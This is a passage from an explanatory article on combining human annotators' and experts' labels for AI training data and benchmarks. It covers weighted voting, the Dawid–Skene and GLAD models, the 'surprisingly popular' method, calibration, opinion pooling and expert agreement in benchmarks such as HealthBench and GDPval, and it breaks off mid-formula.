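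Hakimi and colleagues gave each of their 3,800 training comments one label and each of their 1,200 test comments three or six. The test comments made up less than a quarter of the total but received more than half of the labels. This division is sensible if the training errors are mostly random, because the test labels determine the score of every model tested on them.

Developers who want a majority of three can also collect fewer labels by asking the third annotator only when the first two disagree, as *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes. The result is always the same as if all three had voted. If annotators are independent and each is right 70% of the time, the first two agree on 58% of items, so an item needs 2.42 labels on average instead of 3.

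Better questions may help more than extra labels. Hakimi and colleagues first asked ten workers a single question, whether each comment was anti-immigrant, and agreement was very low (a kappa of 0.175). They then recruited new workers and asked them two questions, whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. In the main study, agreement on the resulting label was between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar scale. The new workers may account for part of the improvement.

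### How many labels a reliable test needs

Many benchmarks use three to five labels per item. The practice goes back to 2008, when Rion Snow and colleagues found that workers on Mechanical Turk agreed well with experts on five language tasks. For rating the emotions in headlines, it took about four workers on average to match one expert. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, object that this practice comes from research on training models, whereas a benchmark has to show reliably which of two models is better.

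Researchers used simulations based on five real sets of labels to find the smallest total number of human labels that would let a statistical test detect that model B was worse than model A. Model A's answers varied in the same way as people's, while model B's were partly random. Each model answered every item as many times as there were annotators.

One or two labels per item worked best for four of the five datasets when the models were scored by how often their most common answer matched the annotators' most common label. The totals for those four ranged from 250 to 2,500 labels. Collecting more labels per item on fewer items made the comparison worse. In one simulation with 2,500 labels, model A scored higher than model B in 86% of trials with one label on each of 2,500 items, but in only 41% with 100 labels on each of 25 items. With more answers per item, B's random errors cancelled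 out and its most common answer was usually the same as A's.

The result was different when they compared the full spread of the models' answers with the spread of human labels. This comparison needed only 250 to 1,000 labels in total, but the best designs had 40 to 240 labels per item. Korn and Welty (2026) warn in their summary of the research, *Building better AI benchmarks*, that one, three or five annotators per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. That advice suits tests of whether a model reflects the range of human opinion. For measuring accuracy against the majority label, fewer labels per item and more items worked better in the simulations.

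The designs with the most labels per item are also less practical than they seem. With 1,000 labels and 120 per item, a test would contain only eight comments. This was enough in the simulation because B was worse on every kind of item. Real models often fail on particular subjects or kinds of question, and eight comments would miss most of them.

The number of labels needed per item depends on their use. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether an AI judge can replace human annotators, recommends at least 100 items and uses three labels for each. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds little benefit in using more than about 20 annotators per item to measure how polarised they are.

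All these totals may be too low when each annotator labels many items, because one person's labels share that person's tendencies. If someone labels 20 comments and the error correlation between those labels is 0.1, the 20 labels count as about seven under the same formula for the effective number. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested the effect on a set of social media comments that people had labelled in batches of 20. Comparing two models' accuracy took 500 labels when the simulation ignored who had given each label, and 2,500 when it kept the batches together.

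Spreading the work over more people reduces this problem, but people from the same pool may still share biases. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the choice of annotator pool changed the measured agreement between AI judges and people by roughly 4 to 7 percentage points, a difference that more labels from one pool would not have revealed.

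## Weighting annotators by their estimated skill

A majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. A developer who knows how accurate each annotator is can get better labels by giving the more accurate ones more weight.

### The best weight for a known accuracy

Suppose an annotator labels comments as "offensive" or "fine" and is right with probability p, whichever label is true. The answer "offensive" is then p / (1 − p) times as likely if the comment is offensive as if it is fine, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio. When annotators make errors independently, their ratios multiply, so the logarithms of the ratios add up:

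ln(odds of "offensive") = ln(prior odds) + Σ sᵢwᵢ, where wᵢ = ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

Here sᵢ is +1 if annotator i answers "offensive" and −1 if they answer "fine". The developer chooses "offensive" if the total is above zero. Berend and Kontorovich's *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits this rule to Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors when annotators are independent and their accuracies are known.

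Suppose one annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 answers "offensive", and two with an accuracy of 0.6 answer "fine". The first has a weight of ln 9 = 2.20. The other two have a weight of ln 1.5 = 0.41 each, or 0.81 together, so the weighted vote is "offensive". If both labels are equally common, the probability that the comment is offensive is 80% (odds of 9 to 2.25). Six annotators with an accuracy of 0.6 would be needed to outvote the first. An unweighted majority of the three would be right 79% of the time, compared with 90% for the best annotator alone.

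An annotator who guesses has a weight of zero. One who is right less than half the time has a negative weight, so their answer counts as evidence for the opposite label.

### Measuring skill with gold-standard items

The simplest estimate of p is the share of gold-standard items an annotator gets right, but it is unreliable when there are few items. Someone who is right 70% of the time should have a weight of 0.85. On ten gold-standard items, they have a 15% chance of getting nine or more right, which would give them a weight of at least 2.20. They also have a 15% chance of getting five or fewer right, which would give them a weight of zero or less.

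A perfect record causes a worse problem, because the weight ln(p / (1 − p)) is infinite when p is 1. An annotator who got six out of six right could outvote any number of others. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to everyone's record prevents this. Six out of six becomes seven out of eight, which gives a weight of 1.95.

Berend and Kontorovich also analyse a more cautious weight for small samples, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This weight is always finite, but it gives exceptionally accurate annotators little extra influence. An annotator who is right 99% of the time gets 0.49 and one who is right 90% of the time gets 0.40, while their log-odds weights are 4.60 and 2.20.

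A developer who knows how accurate annotators are can also decide when to stop buying labels. When two annotators agree, their label is 94% likely to be correct if each is right 80% of the time, and 99% likely if each is right 90% of the time. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) estimates annotators' accuracies from a small set of expert labels, then chooses which images to send to them so that as many labels as possible reach a given level of confidence.

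### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Developers can also estimate skill without any trusted answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on patient records, where several clinicians may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Their algorithm starts from a guess at the labels, usually the majority vote, and alternates between two steps:

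1. Estimate each annotator's accuracy, treating the current labels as correct.
2. Estimate the labels again, giving each annotator the weight that their accuracy deserves.

It stops when the estimates no longer change. In this invented example, five annotators label six comments as offensive (O) or fine (F):

| Comment | A | B | C | D | E | Majority | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
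| 1 | O | O | F | O | O | O | O |
| 2 | F | F | O | O | F | F | F |
| 3 | F | F | F | O | F | F | F |
| 4 | O | O | O | O | F | O | O |
| 5 | F | F | F | F | O | F | F |
| 6 | O | O | F | F | F | F | O |

For simplicity, this example assumes that each annotator is equally accurate on both labels and that the labels are equally common. Judged against the majority label, A and B are right on five of the six comments, and C, D and E on four each. An answer from A or B therefore multiplies the odds of the chosen label by 5, and an answer from C, D or E by 2. On comment 6, the odds of "offensive" are 5 × 5 to 2 × 2 × 2, or 25 to 8, which is a probability of 76%, so the label changes from "fine" to "offensive". The other five labels stay the same, with probabilities of 93% to 98%.

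In the next round, the algorithm compares each annotator's answers with these probabilities, so answering "offensive" on comment 6 counts as 0.76 of a right answer. A and B now have an estimated accuracy of 93%, and the others 53% to 55%. As a result, the probability that comment 6 is offensive rises to 99%. With more rounds, the estimates approach 100% for A and B and 50% for the others, so the algorithm eventually treats A and B as infallible and ignores everyone else.

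Six comments are far too few to justify such certainty. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, warn that the standard algorithm often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are usually implausible. Their software instead starts by assuming that annotators are right 60% of the time, and gives that assumption only about as much weight as eight ratings.

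The full model gives each annotator a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix, with a row for each true label. Suppose an annotator marks half of the offensive comments as offensive and wrongly marks 2% of the fine ones. An "offensive" answer from this person multiplies the odds that the comment is offensive by 25, while a "fine" answer only halves them. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference, which matters most when one label is rare.

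The method is still in use. *DAiSEE* (2016) applied it to about 9,000 video clips rated by annotators for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration. The method can't do much with only two annotators, because their labels don't show which of them is wrong when they disagree. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which used two language models as annotators, started the algorithm from 400 items labelled by people.

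Labels alone also can't rule out that most annotators have the categories backwards. The model fits the data equally well if you reverse every estimated label and change each annotator's accuracy from p to 1 − p. Starting from the majority vote normally leads the algorithm to the solution in which most annotators are right. Even then, *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) points out that it is hard to say in general how good the solution will be.

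### Allowing for difficult items

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that an annotator is equally accurate on all items with the same true label. In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added the difficulty of each item. Their model, GLAD, covers tasks with two labels:

P(annotator i labels item j correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢβⱼ))

Here α is the annotator's skill and β is how easy the item is. An annotator with a skill of 2 is right 95% of the time when β is 1.5, but 62% of the time when β is 0.25. GLAD estimates skill, difficulty and labels together, using the same alternation.

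Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on 1,000 simulated images, half easy and half hard, with 50 simulated annotators. Every annotator was right on the easy images. On the hard ones, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. The majority vote got 11.2% of labels wrong, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, but it was probably the reverse, because with 48 good annotators out of 50 the majority would almost never be wrong.

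The easy images help explain Dawid–Skene's errors. Averaged over all the images, a bad annotator is right 77% of the time and a good one 97.5%, so Dawid–Skene gives a bad annotator a third of a good one's weight, when the right share on the hard images is about an eighteenth.

The gain also appeared with real annotators. Twenty workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs were of real enjoyment or social. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, while majority voting matched them on 72%, a difference of ten photographs. Labelling every smile "social" would have matched the experts on 64%.

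### When annotators share an error

In GLAD, extreme difficulty reduces a skilled annotator to guessing but never makes them more likely to be wrong than right, so the model can't represent an item that misleads most competent people. Dawid–Skene has the same weakness because, as *SURF* (2020) explains, it ties a person's errors to the true label and not to the item. It also treats annotators' errors as independent given the true label, an assumption that *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states.

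Suppose three of five annotators follow the swear-word guideline described earlier and so mislabel the same 27 comments in every 100. The other two consider what each comment means and are right 95% of the time. The three always form the majority, so Dawid–Skene treats their shared errors as correct labels. It estimates that the three are 100% accurate and the other two about 71% accurate, and further rounds don't change these estimates.

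A smaller group can have the same effect if the remaining annotators disagree among themselves. In the table above, the algorithm rated A and B highly because they always agreed. They might be two experts, two people following the same mistaken rule, or one person with two accounts. The labels would look the same in each case, and the algorithm would assign the same level of certainty.

Gold-standard items can distinguish these cases. In the swear-word example, they would show that the three annotators are right 73% of the time and the other two 95%. The combined weight would be 2.98 for the three and 5.89 for the two, so the two would outweigh the three whenever the two agreed. Whitehill and colleagues describe how to hold the labels of such items fixed in GLAD to improve the other estimates. Gold-standard items only help if the people who wrote their answers didn't follow the swear-word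 rule themselves.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a method that can select the right answer when the majority is wrong, without gold-standard items or a record of anyone's past answers. Each person gives their own answer and predicts what percentage of others will give each answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

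Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city in that state, and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, and expect to be in the minority. Both groups predict a larger "yes" vote than there actually is, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

The second question adds information that confidence can't provide. Prelec and colleagues show this with two models in which everyone reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule. The other question is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is:

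| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical, so no method that uses only those can get both questions right. The predictions tell them apart.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, with reductions of 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge. The capitals questions suited the method unusually well because each one asked whether a state's largest city was its capital, which tempts people who know only the city's size to answer yes.

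The artworks show how the method can help with rare labels. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of judging it worth more than $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. The majority vote in effect counted the rarity of expensive works once per person, as with rare blast cells. The new method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to label a work "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

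Later tests were less encouraging. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three preregistered studies on predicting sports results and elections. When students predicted American football games, the method was right 51.4% of the time and the majority 53.9%. Among students who did well on a football quiz, the method did slightly better than the majority (60.2% against 59.0%). It also did slightly better among well-informed people predicting elections (82.7% against 79.6%) and basketball games (67.3% against 65.9%). These gains amount to only 2.5 to 6.5 extra correct predictions per study, with ties counting as half, so they are weak evidence. Among people who merely rated themselves as very knowledgeable about politics, the method did worse than the majority.

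The method did much worse than majority vote in an image-labelling experiment by Yasmin, Hassan and colleagues (2022), *Improving Crowdsourcing-Based Image Classification Through Expanded Input Elicitation and Machine Learning*, in which people looked for a target object in cluttered pictures. It was right on 45% and 53% of images in two sets, compared with 73% and 71% for the majority vote. The researchers had asked only which answer most people would give, not what percentage would give it, and they largely blame the resulting ties. But ties affected only 18 of 136 images, so the method would still have been less accurate if every tie had counted as correct.

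The method depends on a minority having better information and on people being able to predict roughly what others will answer. Someone who overlooks an object in a picture may not know whether others will see it, and someone who sees it may assume that everyone does. If people predict an even split, the method mostly returns the majority answer. This may have limited the gain on general knowledge, where the average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the questions. With more than two possible answers, several can be more popular than predicted, and the method needs a more complex formula.

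The "surprisingly popular" method also assumes that annotators are honest, as *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes. Annotators who want a particular label to win can predict that few others will choose it, which makes it look surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people under a scoring rule that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions.

### Why calibrated annotators can produce a miscalibrated label

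Developers who train on soft labels need trustworthy probabilities as well as right answers, and well-calibrated annotators are not enough to provide them. Suppose nine independent annotators are each right 70% of the time and report 70% confidence. Six label a comment "offensive" and three label it "fine". The vote share for "offensive" is 67%, and the average of their stated probabilities is 57%. Three of the "offensive" answers cancel the three "fine" ones, and the remaining three multiply the odds by (7/3)³, or 12.7. If the two labels are equally common, the probability that the comment is offensive is therefore 93%.

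Multiplying the evidence can instead make the pooled label overconfident. If two annotators are each right 80% of the time and both answer "offensive", the formula for independent annotators gives a 94% probability that they are right. If they always make the same mistakes, the second answer adds nothing and the probability is still 80%. The right figure depends on how much their errors overlap, which can't be determined from either person's calibration.

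In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) compared aggregation methods on 39 human-labelled datasets. Majority vote, with the vote share as its confidence, was underconfident on average, while Dawid–Skene and GLAD were overconfident. They also proved that in a very large crowd of independent annotators, vote shares can be calibrated only if the annotators are practically always right. For example, if a thousand annotators are each right 70% of the time, the vote share will be close to 70%, but the majority will almost always be right.

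They tried two corrections, both of which need some items with known answers. Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With T = 2, a probability of 99% becomes 91%. For two labels, this is the same as recalibrating with a slope of 1/T and no shift. Their own method first averages the probabilities from majority vote, Dawid–Skene and the method being corrected, so that underconfidence and overconfidence partly cancel, and then applies temperature scaling. The table gives the average expected calibration error in percentage points:

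| Method | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Averaging, then temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 11.98 | 10.64 | 8.48 |
| Dawid–Skene | 13.58 | 5.88 | 7.17 |
| GLAD | 13.69 | 6.06 | 6.27 |

Averaging first worked better than temperature scaling alone for majority vote, but slightly worse for Dawid–Skene and GLAD. Temperature scaling probably does little for vote shares because many items get unanimous votes, and no temperature can change a share of exactly 100%.

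The amount of data mattered too. In the six datasets with at least 1,000 items and an average of at least ten labels per item, Dawid–Skene's error before correction was only 5.44 points, compared with 12.31 for majority vote. Temperature scaling reduced Dawid–Skene's error to 1.64, and averaging first reduced majority vote's to 1.92.

A correction that improves calibration for one group of annotators may worsen it for another. On 800 language-inference items, majority vote had a calibration error of 16.9 points with human annotators but about 2 points with eleven language models. For the models, temperature scaling raised the error to 11.9 points, and averaging first raised it to 8.5. Shared errors could explain why the models' vote shares needed no correction, because a large majority is less likely to be right when its members tend to make the same mistakes.

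## Pooling the judgements of experts

Developers hire experts when a label needs knowledge that most annotators lack, as with medical scans or legal advice. Experts are scarce and expensive, and they often disagree. Developers therefore have to decide whether a task needs experts and, if so, how to combine their answers.

### What expertise adds

Experts agree well when a question has a narrow answer. In *Can Large Language Models Make the Grade?* (2024), qualified teachers who marked pupils' short answers as right or wrong agreed 87% of the time (a kappa of 0.75). Agreement is harder to reach on broader questions. In *All That Glitters*, Hardy (2025) found very low reliability among experts who rated the quality of classroom teaching. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) describes a study in which 1,324 evaluators rated classroom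 videos at the end of their training. They were accurate as a group, but some were much more accurate than others. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts graded answers to business problems, and only 46.7% of pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other.

Freeman, Hammel and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling*, asked 12 members of teams that build medical AI why their experts disagreed. Some experts had trained in different traditions, and some tried to catch every possible case while others tried to avoid false alarms. On one project, half of the experts interpreted a question differently from the other half, which made at least half of the data useless. Labelling also differs from experts' usual work. A doctor who assesses glaucoma in a clinic has the patient's history and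 eye-pressure readings, but a labeller may have only one photograph.

A crowd of non-experts can sometimes replace an expert. Duhaime and colleagues (2023) found that crowds on DiagnosUs, the app used in the blood-cell experiments, diagnosed skin lesions more accurately than individual experts. However, Duhaime has ties to the company behind the app, and a panel of experts would have been a tougher comparison than a single expert. Freeman and colleagues also cite a review of 57 papers on medical image labelling by non-experts, according to which several tasks may not suit non-experts.

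Experts are most valuable on items that mislead untrained people in the same way, because adding more lay votes makes those labels worse. Developers can send experts the items on which the crowd disagrees, but this misses any item that fools the whole crowd. Experts can also be biased by their motives, as with the forensic experts who leaned towards the side that hired them.

### Two ways to average probabilities

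Suppose three doctors look at a scan and put the probability of a tumour at 70%, 80% and 90%. The linear opinion pool is a weighted average of their probabilities, with weights that add up to 1:

P = Σ wᵢpᵢ

With equal weights, the answer is 80%. The logarithmic opinion pool averages the log-odds instead:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = Σ wᵢ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

The three log-odds are 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20. Their average is 1.48, which is a probability of 81%.

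The two pools differ more when one expert is nearly certain. If two doctors say 90% and the third says 0.1%, the linear pool gives 60% and the logarithmic pool 30%. An expert who says exactly 0% forces the logarithmic pool to 0%, whatever the others say. The logarithmic pool therefore suits experts who are rarely wrong when they are nearly certain. It would be a poor choice for the Mechanical Turk workers in the blood-cell experiments, who were often wrong when they said 0%.

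The linear pool is convenient for scales such as "none", "mild", "moderate" and "severe" because it gives the same probability for "moderate or worse" whether the developer merges the top two grades before or after pooling. With the logarithmic pool, the two probabilities can differ. But if all the experts learn the same new fact, the logarithmic pool, unlike the linear pool, gives the same result whether the experts update their own probabilities before pooling or the developer updates the pooled one afterwards.

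Both pools are too cautious if each doctor has separate evidence, for example from a scan, a blood test and a physical examination. Bayes' rule then gives

pooled odds = prior odds × Π (expert's odds / prior odds)

where Π means that the terms are multiplied together. If a tumour was as likely as not before anyone looked, the prior odds are 1. Answers of 70%, 80% and 90% then give odds of 7/3 × 4 × 9 = 84, or 99%.

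The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If 90% of such patients have a tumour and the doctors know it, the doctor who says 90% has found no evidence for or against a tumour, and the other two have found evidence against one. The same formula then gives a 51% probability of a tumour.

### Pushing the average towards the extremes

Experts' evidence usually overlaps in part, so the best answer in the example with even prior odds lies somewhere between 81% and 99%. Forecasters often get there by extremising, which means moving a pooled probability closer to 0 or 1. A common method raises the pooled odds to a power a:

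extremised odds = (pooled odds)ᵃ

If a is 1, nothing changes. If a equals the number of experts, the logarithmic pool becomes the Bayesian answer for independent evidence and even prior odds. When the experts are equally skilled and their evidence follows a bell curve with correlation ρ, the right value of a is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), the same formula as for the effective number of annotators. For the three doctors, this gives:

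| Correlation between the doctors' evidence | Power a | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 85% |

Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is never calibrated unless the forecasts are all the same. Such an average tends to be underconfident. In 2014, Baron and colleagues gave two reasons to extremise it, or move it further from 50%. People who know they have only part of the evidence sensibly stay closer to 50% than they would with all of it. Careless errors also pull averages towards 50%, because someone who should say 99% has much more room to err downwards than upwards.

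Extremising is a mistake when the experts share their evidence or their errors. If dust on a camera lens looks like disease to three doctors and each gives an 80% probability of disease, raising the pooled odds to the power of 3 increases that mistaken estimate to 98%. Extremising is also a mistake when the experts are already overconfident enough to offset the underconfidence that averaging introduces.

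For rare conditions, the result depends on which point the probability is pushed away from. Suppose 20% of cells are cancerous and a crowd's average for one cell is 36%. Squaring the odds pushes the probability away from 50% and so lowers it to 24%, even though the crowd considers this cell more likely to be cancerous than the average cell. Pushing it away from the 20% base rate with the same power raises it to 56%. The second recalibration in the rare-cell study by Epping and colleagues made a correction of this kind. Its slope corresponded to a, and its shift set the point that the probabilities moved away from.

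### Cooke's performance weights

Equal weights waste information if some experts are much better than others. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk analysis, developed the best-known method for giving better experts more weight. It is mainly for questions with numerical answers, such as how often a safety valve will fail. For every quantity, each expert gives three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Some of the questions are seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows, and these serve the same purpose as gold-standard items.

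Cooke scores each expert on calibration and information. On 20 seed questions, about one true answer should fall below a calibrated expert's lowest value, nine in each of the two middle ranges and one above the highest value. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. An expert with counts of 1, 8, 9 and 2 scores 0.83, while one with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4, whose ranges are far too narrow, scores 0.006. Narrower ranges earn a higher information score. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. Even if the overconfident expert had twice the information score, the calibrated expert would get about 70 times the weight.

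The performance-weighted combination easily beats equal weights on the seed questions used to set the weights, but this is little evidence that it does better on new questions, which researchers dispute. In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen tested the weights on questions that had not been used to set them and found no reliable advantage. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, repeatedly split the seed questions in each of 33 studies, setting the weights on 80% of the questions and testing them on the rest. The performance-weighted combination did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies.

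That result depends on a score that multiplies calibration by information. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted combinations were less calibrated than the equally weighted ones but about twice as informative. Someone who needs narrow ranges could reasonably prefer performance weights, while equal weights could suit someone who is mainly worried about overconfidence. Gold-standard items for labels are often few, so equal weights are a sensible default until the experts' records clearly differ.

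### Pooling doctors' diagnoses

A simple majority vote can be less accurate than the best voter when the voters' skills differ widely. Suppose the best of three doctors is right 90% of the time, the other two are as accurate as each other, and all three make independent errors. The majority then beats the best doctor only if the other two are each right more than 75% of the time. If each doctor's vote is weighted by the log-odds of being right, two doctors at 75% have exactly the same combined weight as the best one.

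In *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, Kurvers and colleagues (2016) formed simulated groups from more than 140 doctors who had made over 20,000 real diagnoses of breast and skin cancer. The groups were more accurate than their best member when the members were similarly accurate, but not when their accuracy differed too much. In *Diagnoses*, a press release about the study, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development recommends choosing group members by accuracy, for example when two doctors independently read the same mammogram.

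*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found the same pattern for images of the spine, although the groups generally beat their average member. Pooling also makes a patient's diagnosis depend less on which doctor they see. *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2021) found that pooling reduced differences in accuracy and in the tendency to say "yes" in cancer diagnosis, fingerprint analysis and forecasting.

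Most diagnoses have more than two possible answers. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students list possible diagnoses in order. A person's top choice scored 1 point, their second ½ and their third ⅓. If one doctor lists pneumonia and then asthma, and another lists asthma and then heart failure, asthma comes first with 1.5 points. An answer counted as correct if its top three diagnoses included one the case's author had intended.

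Individuals were right 62.5% of the time and groups of nine 85.6%. Part of the gain could come from naming more diagnoses, since a group that lists three has more chances to be right than a person who lists one. But when Barnett and colleagues took only one diagnosis from each person and one from each group, groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 percentage points.

Groups of non-specialists also beat single specialists. On 166 cases in their own field, specialists were right 66.3% of the time. Pairs of doctors from other fields were right 77.7% of the time, and groups of nine were right 85.5% of the time. Specialists beat individual non-specialists by only about two points, so a group didn't have to make up for much missing knowledge. Trainees and students made up nearly 80% of the participants, and teaching cases may differ from those of ordinary patients.

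In that study, a person had to decide whether each answer matched the intended diagnosis. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* used software to match and pool the diagnoses on 1,333 cases from the same platform. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Collective intelligence can help reduce medical misdiagnoses*, individuals were right 46% of the time and groups of ten 76%.

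### Adjudication

An expert who notices something the others missed will lose a majority vote. Adjudication lets that expert point it out, or gives another expert the final decision. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared adjudication with majority voting on 1,958 photographs of the retina. Three retina specialists separately graded each image for eye damage caused by diabetes, then discussed each image they disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

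Individual specialists found between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that the final consensus judged to be moderate or worse disease. Taking their majority vote raised this to 88.1%, and the remaining 11.9% were found only through adjudication. Each specialist's false alarm rate was about 1%.

These figures make adjudication look more accurate than it was, because the consensus counted as correct by definition. The specialists discussed only the images on which they had disagreed, so if all three missed a sign of disease, the image stayed "healthy" and nobody counted an error. The majority's 88.1% is close to what three specialists with independent errors would achieve, but this isn't good evidence of independence, since the method misses mistakes that all three made.

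There are still good reasons to think the consensus was more accurate than the vote. Krause and colleagues also had three general ophthalmologists grade the images, and a specialist reviewed the 193 cases in which their majority grade differed from the consensus. In 36% of these cases, the majority had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels. In another 20%, the disagreement was caused by an artefact, such as dust on the lens. Experts can check such details once someone points them out. The specialists also agreed on more precise boundaries between grades as they worked, so some of the benefit came from better definitions. A developer could write these into the guidelines before labelling starts.

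The choice of answer key affected how much improvement the team measured. When the consensus was the key, training on higher-resolution images raised the model's AUC for mild or worse disease from 0.952 to 0.984. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a diseased image above a healthy one.) With the majority vote as the key, the gain was only about 0.01. Adjudicating every image would have been too expensive, so the team trained on more than 1.6 million images with cheaper labels and used 3,737 adjudicated images to choose between model designs.

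### Expert labels in current AI tests

Open-ended AI answers give experts more room to disagree than photographs do. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, splits the judgement into separate criteria. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, and an AI grader decides which criteria an answer meets. Physicians also judged a sample of answers to check the grader.

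*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had only two graders. Because physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, two of them would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Their 77.5% agreement therefore gives a kappa of only about 0.36. OpenAI used a measure that allows for the imbalance between met and unmet criteria, and found agreement of 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and the AI grader.

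Missing information contributed more to disagreement than some physicians being stricter than others. Stable differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and removing the votes of seven outliers barely changed the disagreement rate. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases without such uncertainty. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%. Better-written conversations should therefore reduce disagreement, but missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in it. Most of the rest was specific to the case, and it is impossible to tell how much of that was carelessness because no physician judged the same case twice.

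OpenAI's GDPval tests work products such as slide decks and spreadsheets. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals compare AI work with a human expert's, without saying which was which. A comparison took more than an hour on average. Each grader's verdict H was 1 if they preferred the AI's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and ½ for a tie, and agreement was the average of

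1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two graders score 0 if they disagree completely and ½ if one calls a tie and the other has a clear preference. Human graders averaged 70.8% agreement with each other, and an automated grader averaged 65.7% agreement with them. Graders who picked among the three verdicts at random would average 56%. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's, so it may well be lower for today's stronger models.

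Experts can agree almost perfectly when they are checking facts. Human graders in *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, reached 99.8% on the same measure when checking facts such as whether a computed value fell within a set tolerance. A report can pass every such check and still be badly argued, so the choice of criteria matters as much as the level of agreement.

Research proposals are even harder to judge. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score proposals for experiments from 1 to 5. Two researchers who compared the same pair of proposals initially agreed only 53% of the time. The team then had researchers discuss their scores in pairs and revise them. For the final benchmark, the team kept 92 comparisons in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart. The team estimated that researchers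 outside that discussion would match these labels 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60%.

The 77% figure covers only comparisons that the team had selected for being clear, so it is weak evidence of how well researchers judge proposals in general. It is based on 85 comparisons with many proposals in common and could easily be off by ten percentage points. A stricter calculation, using only researchers who had scored both proposals in a comparison, gave 83% but covered just 50 comparisons. A reader who commented on *TASTE* estimated that researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

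### What an agreement ceiling means

Developers often treat agreement between experts as a ceiling, on the reasoning that a model can't be expected to match people better than they match each other. The figure is a useful human baseline, but a model can exceed it. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and each expert independently finds it with probability a. Two experts then agree with probability

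A = a² + (1 − a)²

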